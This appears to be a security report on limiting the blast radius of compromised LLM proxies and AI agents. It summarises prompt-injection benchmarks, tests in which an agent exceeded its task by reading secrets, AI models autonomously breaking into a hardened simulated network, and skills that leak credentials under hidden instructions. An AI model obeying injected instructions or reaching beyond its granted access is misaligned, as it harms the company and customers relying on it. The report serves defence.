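Egress rules should list the permitted addresses. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the attackers contacted one server by its IP address on an unusual port. They also used a domain name that contained the IP address, to avoid filters that block domains by reputation. A list of known bad domains could easily have missed both, but a list of permitted ones would have blocked them. An attacker might still send stolen data to a permitted model provider using the attacker's own account, and a firewall that checks only the domain name can't distinguish that request from the company's. Strict rules also break features that fetch web pages or images from user-supplied addresses.

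### Microsoft's recommendations

In August 2026, Microsoft advised treating AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Tier 0 systems are those whose takeover endangers everything else, such as the servers that manage all of a company's accounts. Companies usually let only a few people administer them, from specially protected computers. Many LLM proxies began as a convenience for developers and have never had these restrictions.

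Several of the recommendations concern access to the proxy. Operators should install updates, require a login for both the API and the web page, and keep management interfaces off the public internet. Each team should have virtual keys with spending limits, and nobody should share the master key. Microsoft also recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. That would have prevented the attackers from finding the keys by searching the environment, but not from requesting them from the store.

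On the machine itself, Microsoft recommends a dedicated service account, database permissions limited to the necessary objects, and a private network address for the database. Operators should block outbound connections unless a rule allows them, and should filter and log domain name lookups. Where practical, they should also prevent programs from running in temporary folders.

Alerts can help operators notice an attack. A proxy that forwards model requests has little reason to start a command shell or a download tool, and in the LiteLLM case such activity was the earliest useful sign of the break-in. Operators can set an alert for this activity and for changes to scheduled tasks and SSH keys. LiteLLM can start MCP servers as local programs, so a company that uses this feature will get some false alarms.

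Microsoft's advice is worth taking seriously because it closely follows from what the attackers did in three break-ins. But Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop or how much work they take, and it sells some of the monitoring products it recommends.

### Authority that agents inherit

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) applies the idea of ambient authority to agents in the cloud. A coding agent may need a command shell to run tests. Every command it runs then inherits the container's environment variables and network access, even though running tests doesn't require the company's cloud keys or internal services.

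An agent can also gain access indirectly. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that can start jobs in the company's build system. The sandbox confines the agent's own process but not those jobs, which may have production credentials and permission to deploy software. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the agent to the build system and everything beyond it.

Goel tested four such risks with an agent based on GPT-5.1, running each test ten times without a countermeasure and ten times with one. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret.

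| Risk | Countermeasure | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell when file tools would do | Shorter list of tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36 seconds |
| Following instructions hidden in a repository | Filtering the content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,219 seconds |
| Reading secrets from environment variables | Removing them from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +23 seconds |
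| Sending out secrets through a build script | Checking the script against a policy | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −208 seconds |

Filtering text was the least effective countermeasure and by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed something. Removing the secrets added almost no overhead and resulted in zero unsafe runs out of ten. But a sample this small is still compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 26%, and the tasks were artificial ones that didn't need the secrets.

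Goel assumes that attackers can influence the agent only through text. Attackers with remote code execution could ignore the shorter list of tools, but they still couldn't read a secret that isn't on the machine.

### How much legitimate work is lost?

An evaluation has to count lost work as well as prevented attacks, because a security tool that blocks everything is safe but leaves the agent unable to work. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) call the two possible mistakes excessive agency, when an agent has permissions it doesn't need, and insufficient agency, when it lacks a tool its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that AgenTRIM checks an agent's tools before deployment and then narrows the choice at each step. The refund agent might start with only the order lookup and get the refund tool after finding the order.

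The same review divides least privilege for agents into levels. For the refund agent, developers can limit which tools it sees, when it may call them, the order and amount in each call, and how much customer data comes back. If it hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent should get only the access its part requires.

Researchers often test such limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some tools return text with hidden instructions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defenses on 76 AgentDojo tasks, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. With no defense and no attack, the agent completed 67.1% of the tasks.

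| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for hidden instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Choosing the relevant tools before the agent starts | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier prevented the agent from completing 19 of the 51 tasks it could otherwise complete, while the tool filter prevented none. Giving the agent fewer tools can evidently help it as well, since it has fewer wrong choices to make.

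*CT0* (2026) found a similar gap between two of its guards. One cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, down from 23 to 13 out of 32. With the other, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed text filter stopped every attack, but under attack the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used two kinds of attack, and a text filter would probably do worse against unfamiliar ones.

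Least privilege also depends on what the component that sets permissions can read. *Trident* (2026) points out that Progent, an earlier system, updates its rules after reading tools' results, so hidden instructions in a result can widen the agent's permissions. Trident's planner receives placeholders instead of the results' text, and a user reviews sensitive requests. With one model, 1 of 909 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. But reviews take time, and users who see many requests may stop reading them carefully.

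These tests mostly involve prompt injection, so they don't show how well a limit survives RCE. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer by inserting the malicious tool request directly, as if the attacker had full control of the model. The limit can then work only if something outside the model enforces it. If the attacker has RCE on the agent's machine, the limit must also be enforced on a different machine, such as the MCP server. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a policy before it runs, and including the agent's and user's identities in the check. An attacker on the agent's machine could lie about who the user is unless the user's identity comes with proof from elsewhere.

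The field has no agreed way to score least-privilege defenses. *Authorization Architectures* proposes counting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes Ajar, a measure of how much privilege a defense leaves open, which is closer to blast radius than an attack rate is. Many developers aren't yet choosing between defenses. Of the 35 who took part in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 had set up access control for their agents' data and tools.

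### Doesn't a proxy need a large blast radius?

Companies install an LLM proxy to keep their provider keys in one place. If the proxy must be able to use every key, an attacker who controls it can use them too, so least-privilege design seems to have little access left to remove.

Without a proxy, each application holds its own provider key. Suppose there are 40 applications, each with a 2% chance of a break-in per year, and a stolen key costs $20,000. The expected loss is 40 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $16,000 a year. With a proxy, each application holds only a virtual key with a $100 budget, which reduces the expected loss from the applications to 40 × 0.02 × $100 = $80 a year. But a break-in on the proxy would expose all 40 provider keys and cost $800,000. The proxy therefore lowers the total expected loss only if its own chance of a break-in is below ($16,000 − $80) / $800,000, or about 2% a year.

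The proxy has to be about as hard to break into as the average application behind it. A LiteLLM proxy on the public internet in 2026, with every feature turned on, may well not meet that standard, while one on a private network that does little besides forwarding could meet it easily. The sum also treats one loss of $800,000 as no worse than 40 losses of $20,000, but a small company might survive only the smaller losses.

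Some benefits of a proxy are hard to quantify. Its log shows how much each application spends, so an administrator may notice a stolen key sooner. If an application is compromised, the administrator can revoke its virtual key without touching the other 39. These benefits are mostly lost when the proxy itself is compromised, because the attacker can alter the log and use the provider keys elsewhere. Copying the log to another machine and setting limits in the provider accounts preserves some of them.

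The main proxy also doesn't need to hold the provider keys, although the objection assumes it does. A company could keep them in a small forwarding service on another machine. The main proxy would check virtual keys, run guardrails and connect to tools, then pass each model request to the forwarding service, which would add the provider key and send the request to a fixed address.

An attacker with RCE on the main proxy could still read conversations and call models, up to any limit enforced by the forwarding service on the second machine. They couldn't copy the keys or have them sent elsewhere, and they would lose access once the operator cut off the proxy. If a cloud service accepts signed requests, the second machine could return just a signature to the proxy. Many model providers expect the key itself in each request, so the forwarding service usually has to forward the whole request.

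The forwarding service also has a large blast radius, but it has far fewer features that could contain a flaw. It adds a short delay and another machine that can fail, and users can no longer choose arbitrary provider addresses. I expect the service to be worth these drawbacks for a company with valuable keys and a complicated proxy, though I base this on reasoning about the design, not on a published test.

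### Does segmentation still slow a capable attacker?

Segmentation, which divides a network into separate parts, has traditionally forced attackers to do slow, skilled work at each boundary. AI may make that work faster and easier. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks in the series, Zero Energy did not contain a deliberate route for the attacker to find.

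*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate, management and research use. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, the machines had automatic protection, and administrators had a dedicated workstation. The models started on a machine with network access but no Windows credentials, and had to obtain the stored password hash of the research group's administrator.

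| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research and built their own tools. AISI had reported only in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

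The test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to connect from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately next time.

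The router mistake removed one of the network's intended boundaries, so the test can't show whether that boundary would have held. The remaining boundaries didn't stop either model, which is still relevant because real companies make mistakes with routers too. The test also can't show how much time segmentation added, since AISI did not run the models on the same network without it.

Fifteen hours is still much longer than the minutes AI agents have taken to steal credentials from decoys and copy a database. A team that isolated the first compromised machine within four hours would have interrupted even the fastest run. The delay helps little if nobody notices the intrusion. CISA's testers gained control of the central Windows accounts at two critical infrastructure organizations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA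 Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency expects such attacks to be detectable for now, and expects freely downloadable models to gain comparable abilities during 2027. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also shows limits, reporting that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware but none in the top tier.

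Most attackers don't yet need advanced techniques. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but told companies that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Martin (2026) also reports, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that when AI models reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

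Some of the measures in this section are more durable than others against the stronger models. A capable attacker may find a flaw in a firewall or login that isn't on the graph, but a compromised proxy can't expose a provider key that the company has deleted or customer data that never passes through it. An operator with limited time should therefore remove what the proxy doesn't need before adding barriers around what remains.

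## How should credentials be scoped, and how much does it save?

After an operator removes the credentials a program doesn't need, an attacker who takes over the program can still use the rest. The damage then depends on each credential's scope. The table shows six kinds of limit, applied to the refund agent from the earlier example with invented figures.

| Limit | For the refund agent | What an attacker could do without it |
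|---|---|---|
| Resource | Orders from the past 90 days | Read five years of orders |
| Action | Read orders and issue refunds | Redirect payouts to their own bank account |
| Amount | 20 refunds per 24 hours, at most $50 each | Refund every order on record |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | Use a forgotten copy months later |
| Permitted caller | The agent's own machine | Use the credential from anywhere |
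| User on whose behalf it acts | The customer who complained | Look up or refund any customer |

An attacker can copy a credential to their own machine or use it from the compromised host. Some limits block only the use of copies elsewhere. For example, if a database accepts a password only from the agent's IP address, the password won't work from the attacker's machine, but it will still work from the agent's host.

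A limit on a credential also works only if the code enforces it correctly. LiteLLM's list of allowed endpoints was supposed to restrict a virtual key, but it let ordinary users reach admin functions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about a related mistake, in which a server trusts the permissions listed in a token without doing its own check.

### Virtual keys with budgets

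How much a thief can spend with a stolen virtual key depends on both the key's budget and how often that budget resets. Operators can set the reset period in units from seconds to days, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*. If a key has a $100 budget, a thief can spend about $100 a month when the budget resets every 30 days, but about $3,000 when it resets daily.

LiteLLM applies a user's own budget only to keys that don't belong to a team, so operators need to set a limit on each team key or on the team itself.

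Budgets can overshoot because a proxy can calculate the exact cost of a request only after the model has answered. The documentation for Bifrost, another LLM proxy, gives an example in which a $2 request takes a key's spending from $9 to $11 on a $10 budget. The proxy then blocks the next request. If 50 such requests arrived at once with the key at $9, a proxy that checks this way might let them all through, bringing the key's spending to $109. It could avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost of each request from the budget before forwarding it.

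A virtual key's budget still limits an attacker who copies the key from an application or stays on the application's host, because the key works only through the proxy. But the budget doesn't limit an attacker who controls the proxy. LiteLLM records each key's spending in its own database, so that attacker may be able to reset the total to zero. More simply, they can take the provider key and call the provider directly.

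A virtual key protects the provider key from the proxy's users, but not from an attacker on the proxy. Microsoft recommends per-team spending limits, but these would not have capped the attackers' spending in its own LiteLLM case, because the attackers were already on the proxy. Only a limit set in the provider account, or on another machine that holds the provider key, could have capped it.

### Database roles

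Database roles work well for limiting which data an agent can reach and what it can do with it, as with the earlier view that shows the refund agent only recent orders. They are much worse at limiting how much data the agent reads. A role that can read one customer's record can usually read all of them, and a single query can return 2 million rows. To limit the rate, a company can put a small lookup service on another machine between the agent and the database. The service accepts one order number at a time, counts the requests and holds the database password so that the agent never has it.

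Limiting access to one user's data is also difficult. PostgreSQL's row-level security can return only the rows that belong to a particular customer. In many applications, a setting on the database connection identifies that customer. This protects against a programmer who forgets a filter, but an attacker on the agent's host can change the setting to read each customer's data in turn. To prevent this, the customer's identity has to arrive in a form that the agent can't forge.

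### Short lifetimes and workload identity

An attacker who controls a machine can keep requesting new temporary credentials through the machine's workload identity. Short lifetimes therefore help much more when a credential leaks through a log or a backup.

Suppose a credential lasts *T* hours and an attacker controls the host for *D* hours. A single leaked copy works for at most *T* hours. An attacker on the host can take a fresh copy just before the operator cuts them off, so they have access for up to *D* + *T* hours.

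| Credential lifetime | One leaked copy | Attacker on the host for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Up to 12 hours | Up to 60 hours |
| 1 hour | Up to 1 hour | Up to 49 hours |

Shortening a credential's lifetime from 12 hours to one cuts the exposure from a leaked copy by 92%, but from a compromised host by only 18%. Faster detection and narrower permissions help more when the host is compromised.

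Still, any expiry date is better than none. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a master key that had been public for 136 days and had not been revoked, so a 90-day lifetime would have stopped the attack at its first step.

Many systems pair a short-lived access token with a *refresh token*, which a program uses to get new access tokens. A stolen refresh token can undo the benefit of short lifetimes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires login services to regularly replace the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop applications. Each refresh token usually works only once, so if a thief and the real program both try the same one, the second attempt fails and exposes the theft. An attacker on the host can avoid this by waiting for the program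 to refresh and then reading the new token.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth is a widely used standard in which an *authorization server* issues access tokens that let programs act for users. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, describe how a program can trade one token for another with fewer rights. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. A customer logs in and complains about a parcel. The agent sends the MCP server a token that names the customer and is valid only at that server.
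2. The MCP server sends the token to the authorization server, along with its own identifier and secret, and asks for a token to read orders.
3. The authorization server checks the request and issues a token for that customer, valid only at the orders service.
4. The orders service checks the token and returns that customer's orders.

In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. An attacker who copies it can access one customer's orders for up to a minute but can't use it at the payment service.

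An attacker who stays on the MCP server can exchange every token that arrives. If 300 of the company's 2 million customers contact the help desk during the break-in, the attacker can read those 300 customers' orders. A shared database password would open all 2 million records, so the limit holds only if the MCP server doesn't also have one.

The authorization server should require the MCP server's own secret in step 2. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for others. The program should also ask for one service at a time, because the new token grants every requested permission at every requested service. If it asks for "read" and "refund" at both the orders service and the payment service, it gets four rights when the agent needs two.

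Exchanging a token for a new one doesn't cancel the original, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. This hardly matters if the new token lasts a minute, but if it lasts a day, an operator who revokes only the customer's original token may leave the attacker with a working one.

The new token can identify the customer alone, which the standard calls *impersonation*, or both the customer and the agent acting for them, which it calls *delegation*. With impersonation, the orders service can't tell the agent from the customer. Delegation is better for investigating a break-in because the service's log can show which requests came through the agent.

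These chains can be long. An MCP deployment can cross several systems and organizations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). In the April draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. A company can make delegation work within its own systems, but it shouldn't assume that an outside service will be able to interpret its tokens.

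### May an MCP server pass on a client's token?

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, requires a server to check that each token was issued for that server, and forbids it from accepting or passing on any other (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). If the server needs to call an outside service such as GitHub, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

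If five services accept the same token and pass it among themselves, an attacker who takes over any one of them can copy the token and use it at the other four. Using a separate token for each service prevents the attacker from reusing a client's token elsewhere, though they can still take any outside tokens the compromised server holds.

Passing tokens on also makes logs less reliable. The outside service may record a request under the wrong identity, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its callers apart. A client that can use the same token directly at the outside service can also bypass any rate limit on the MCP server.

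LiteLLM's option to forward a caller's GitHub token seems to conflict with this rule when the proxy acts as the MCP server. Token exchange also lets the outside service check each user's permissions, without forwarding the original token, but only if that service's authorization server supports it.

The MCP specification leaves two large gaps. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply without requiring a token. Its authorization rules also cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program should get its credentials "from the environment", which often means environment variables, where attackers look first.

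To keep permissions narrow, the specification has clients start with few and ask for more when a request fails. But a client that asks for more also asks for everything it had before, so that it doesn't lose access. An agent that reads orders in the morning, issues a refund at noon and edits a customer's address in the afternoon may finish the day with a token for all three. Someone who steals that token in the evening can then do all three, rather than only read orders. Starting each task with a new, narrow token avoids this but requires more approval requests.

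### Tokens that work for only one sender

MCP uses *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. A *sender-constrained* token works only for a caller that can also prove it has a particular private key.

There are two standard ways to tie a token to the program that uses it. *RFC 8705* ties the token to a certificate that the program presents when it opens an encrypted connection. *RFC 9449* describes DPoP, in which the program attaches a signed proof to each request. The proof includes the request's address and method, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the key that the authorization server tied to the token.

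Either method prevents an attacker who copies only the token from using it. But if the private key is in an ordinary file beside the token, the attacker can copy both. The protection is much stronger when the key is in hardware, or in another store that signs requests without releasing the key.

Even then, an attacker on the host can ask the store to sign. Fett and colleagues consider this attack by malicious code in a web browser and conclude that the only feasible defense at that level is probably to keep the code out. The same reasoning applies to an attacker with RCE on a proxy.

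The attacker might also prepare proofs with future dates and take them away to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

These methods do help when the attacker controls the server that receives the tokens. An attacker on an MCP server could normally collect users' tokens as they arrive and use them from another machine. If the tokens are sender-constrained and the private keys stay on the users' computers, the collected tokens are useless.

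A DPoP proof covers a request's address and method but not its contents, so it doesn't limit what the request does. MCP clients usually send all their tool calls to one address on a server, so looking up an order and issuing a refund use the same address and method. The service still has to enforce limits on actions and amounts. Neither method helps with an ordinary provider key, because the provider has to support it and many accept the key alone.

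### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps credentials on a separate machine and gives programs limited use of them. Some brokers hand out temporary credentials. Others, like the forwarding service for provider keys described earlier, make the program's request themselves and return only the result.

Obot's *MCP Token Security* gives a reason to prefer brokers that make the request themselves. An attacker who steals a token for HubSpot, a customer-management service, from a compromised MCP client can use it directly at HubSpot, and the company's MCP logs won't record this. Obot is a vendor with an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because a client that never has the token can't leak it.

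An attacker on the client's host can still send requests to the broker, which will carry them out within its limits. If the broker parses the requests, it can limit the size of each refund and cap refunds at, say, 20 a day. A broker that only adds a key to whatever it receives would forward a $5,000 refund the same way as a $5 one.

The client also must prove its identity to the broker, so it still holds one credential. An attacker who copies that credential can use the broker from elsewhere unless the broker restricts the caller, perhaps with a sender-constrained token. Like the forwarding service, the broker has a large blast radius, so it should run as little other software as possible.

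### Why secrets should stay out of program output

Limiting who can use a credential, and for how long, matters more when copies end up in unexpected places. Agents create a new place for copies to end up, the model's context, which is the text the model works from. An agent framework usually adds whatever a tool prints to that context. If a developer prints an access token while testing and forgets to remove the print statement, the token becomes part of the conversation.

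The framework then sends the token through the proxy to the model provider, often again with every later request, and may save it in the conversation history. A prompt injection can contain instructions to repeat the token. In the refund example, the model isn't given the payment key, but a carelessly written error message could still reveal it.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., April 2026) measured how common such mistakes are. Skills are add-ons that combine written instructions for a model with programs for it to run. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace. They searched these for code and instructions that handled secrets in risky ways, and ran 3,156 of them in a sandbox with fake credentials. Each of those ran three times under normal conditions and three times with hidden instructions in the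 material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

They found 1,708 problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. If the rest of the marketplace is similar, about 5,200 of its skills have such problems. Developers had made mistakes in 437 of the 520 skills, and the other 83 were malicious.

Printed output and similar exposure accounted for 1,007 problems, or 73.5% of the 1,371 accidental ones and 59% of the total. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token, so the model received a lasting credential as well as a temporary one.

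It is less clear how easily these leaks happen in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials during normal execution, but they also classify 237 as behaving normally until hidden instructions triggered the leak. Both figures can't be right if "normal" has its plain meaning. The sample also comes from one marketplace, and the researchers analyzed only Python and JavaScript code in depth. The study is good evidence that the mistake is common, but the researchers didn't count how many credentials were stolen.

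Another 249 problems were secrets written directly into a skill's files. Developers fixed 91.6% of them after the researchers reported them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. The owner therefore has to revoke an exposed secret as well as delete it from the original code.

About 72% of the skills with these hardcoded secrets showed signs of AI-assisted development, and the researchers suggest that coding assistants spread the practice. But they give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so coding assistants may simply be common among people who write skills.

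Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognizable credentials from output before it reaches the model. A filter can spot an Amazon key by its standard prefix, but it will probably miss an encoded key or a database password that looks like an ordinary word. Keeping the secret out of the tool's process altogether is more dependable, for example by having a broker make the request. If a tool must hold a secret, its developer can print that the login succeeded without printing the token.

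### Two designs and an undetected break-in

An invented example shows how much these limits can save. An attacker takes over an agent's host and nobody notices for 48 hours. In design A, the host has a provider key that lets the attacker spend $1,000 an hour, a payment key that can move a $300,000 balance, and a password that gives access to 2 million customer records. In design B, systems outside the host enforce limits on all three.

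| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 48 hours × $1,000 = $48,000 | 2 days × $500 = $1,000 |
| Payments | The whole balance: $300,000 | 2 days × 20 refunds × $50 = $2,000 |
| Maximum monetary loss | $348,000 | $3,000 |
| Customer records exposed | 2,000,000 | 48 hours × 60 lookups = 2,880 |

Design B reduces the maximum monetary loss by about 99% and the number of exposed records by a factor of nearly 700. The payment limits account for $298,000 of the $345,000 saved. A company with time to fix only one monetary limit should start with payments, even though people usually associate an LLM proxy with the provider key.

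These are maximum losses, not predictions. An attacker might never find the payment key, or might see no profit in issuing refunds to strangers. The monetary totals leave out the costs of exposed records, such as notifying customers.

The total loss also depends on how the limit resets. The $3,000 figure assumes that the break-in covers exactly two 24-hour allowance periods. If allowances reset at midnight and the attacker arrives at noon on Monday, the 48 hours span parts of three days, so the attacker can spend three allowances, or $4,500. A rolling limit, which counts everything in the previous 24 hours, prevents most of this extra spending. Any overshoot of the budget would add a little more.

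Finding the attacker sooner does little to reduce the loss in design A. If the company notices after two hours, it could already have lost $302,000, because moving the balance and copying the records may take only minutes. In design B, the attacker could by then have used one day's allowance of $1,500 and looked up 120 records.

Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't cap the total. METR's intruder used a stolen key for three weeks. In that time, the company could lose up to $31,500 and expose up to 30,240 records under design B. It still needs alerts, and perhaps a monthly cap that only a person can raise.

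The limits can also delay legitimate refunds. On a day with 25 of them, five customers have to wait or a person has to approve their refunds. An attacker who uses up the allowance also leaves none for real customers. The right limit is somewhat above the number of refunds the agent issues on a normal busy day, which the company can find in its records.

### The same limits on the compromised host

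Now suppose the numbers in design B stay the same, but code on the agent's host enforces some of them. The host must then hold the powerful credential, and the code controls how it is used. An attacker with RCE can change the code, or bypass it and use the credential directly.

| Limits enforced on the compromised host | Maximum monetary loss | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | 2,880 |
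| Model spending only | $50,000 | 2,880 |
| Refunds only | $301,000 | 2,880 |
| Record lookups only | $3,000 | 2,000,000 |
| All three | $348,000 | 2,000,000 |

With all three limits on the host, the result is the same as in design A, even though the company's settings page may show a $500 budget and a 20-refund cap. The budget could still stop overspending caused by an agent's mistake or by a prompt injection that works only through the agent's normal tools.

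The losses may also continue past 48 hours, because the attacker can copy the powerful credentials. A copied provider key still works after the operator cleans the host, and could cost another $24,000 for each day it keeps working. In design B, the host holds only credentials for the services that enforce the limits. A copied credential is subject to the same limits and stops working once the operator revokes it.

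A limit is "outside the host" only if it is on a machine or in an account that the attacker can't control from the host. A budget on an LLM proxy meets this test if the attacker is on the agent's host, but not if the attacker is on the proxy. A refund limit in a separate container may not meet it if the agent's container has access to the Docker socket. A limit in the payment processor's account may not meet it if a key on the host can change that account's settings.

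An operator can use test accounts to check whether the limits would hold against an attacker with RCE. From the agent's host, but without using the agent's own code, they can try to issue a 21st refund, look up a 61st record in an hour and call a model after spending $500. They should try every credential they can find on the host, not only the ones the agent normally uses. If any of these requests succeeds, that limit depends on code the attacker can bypass.
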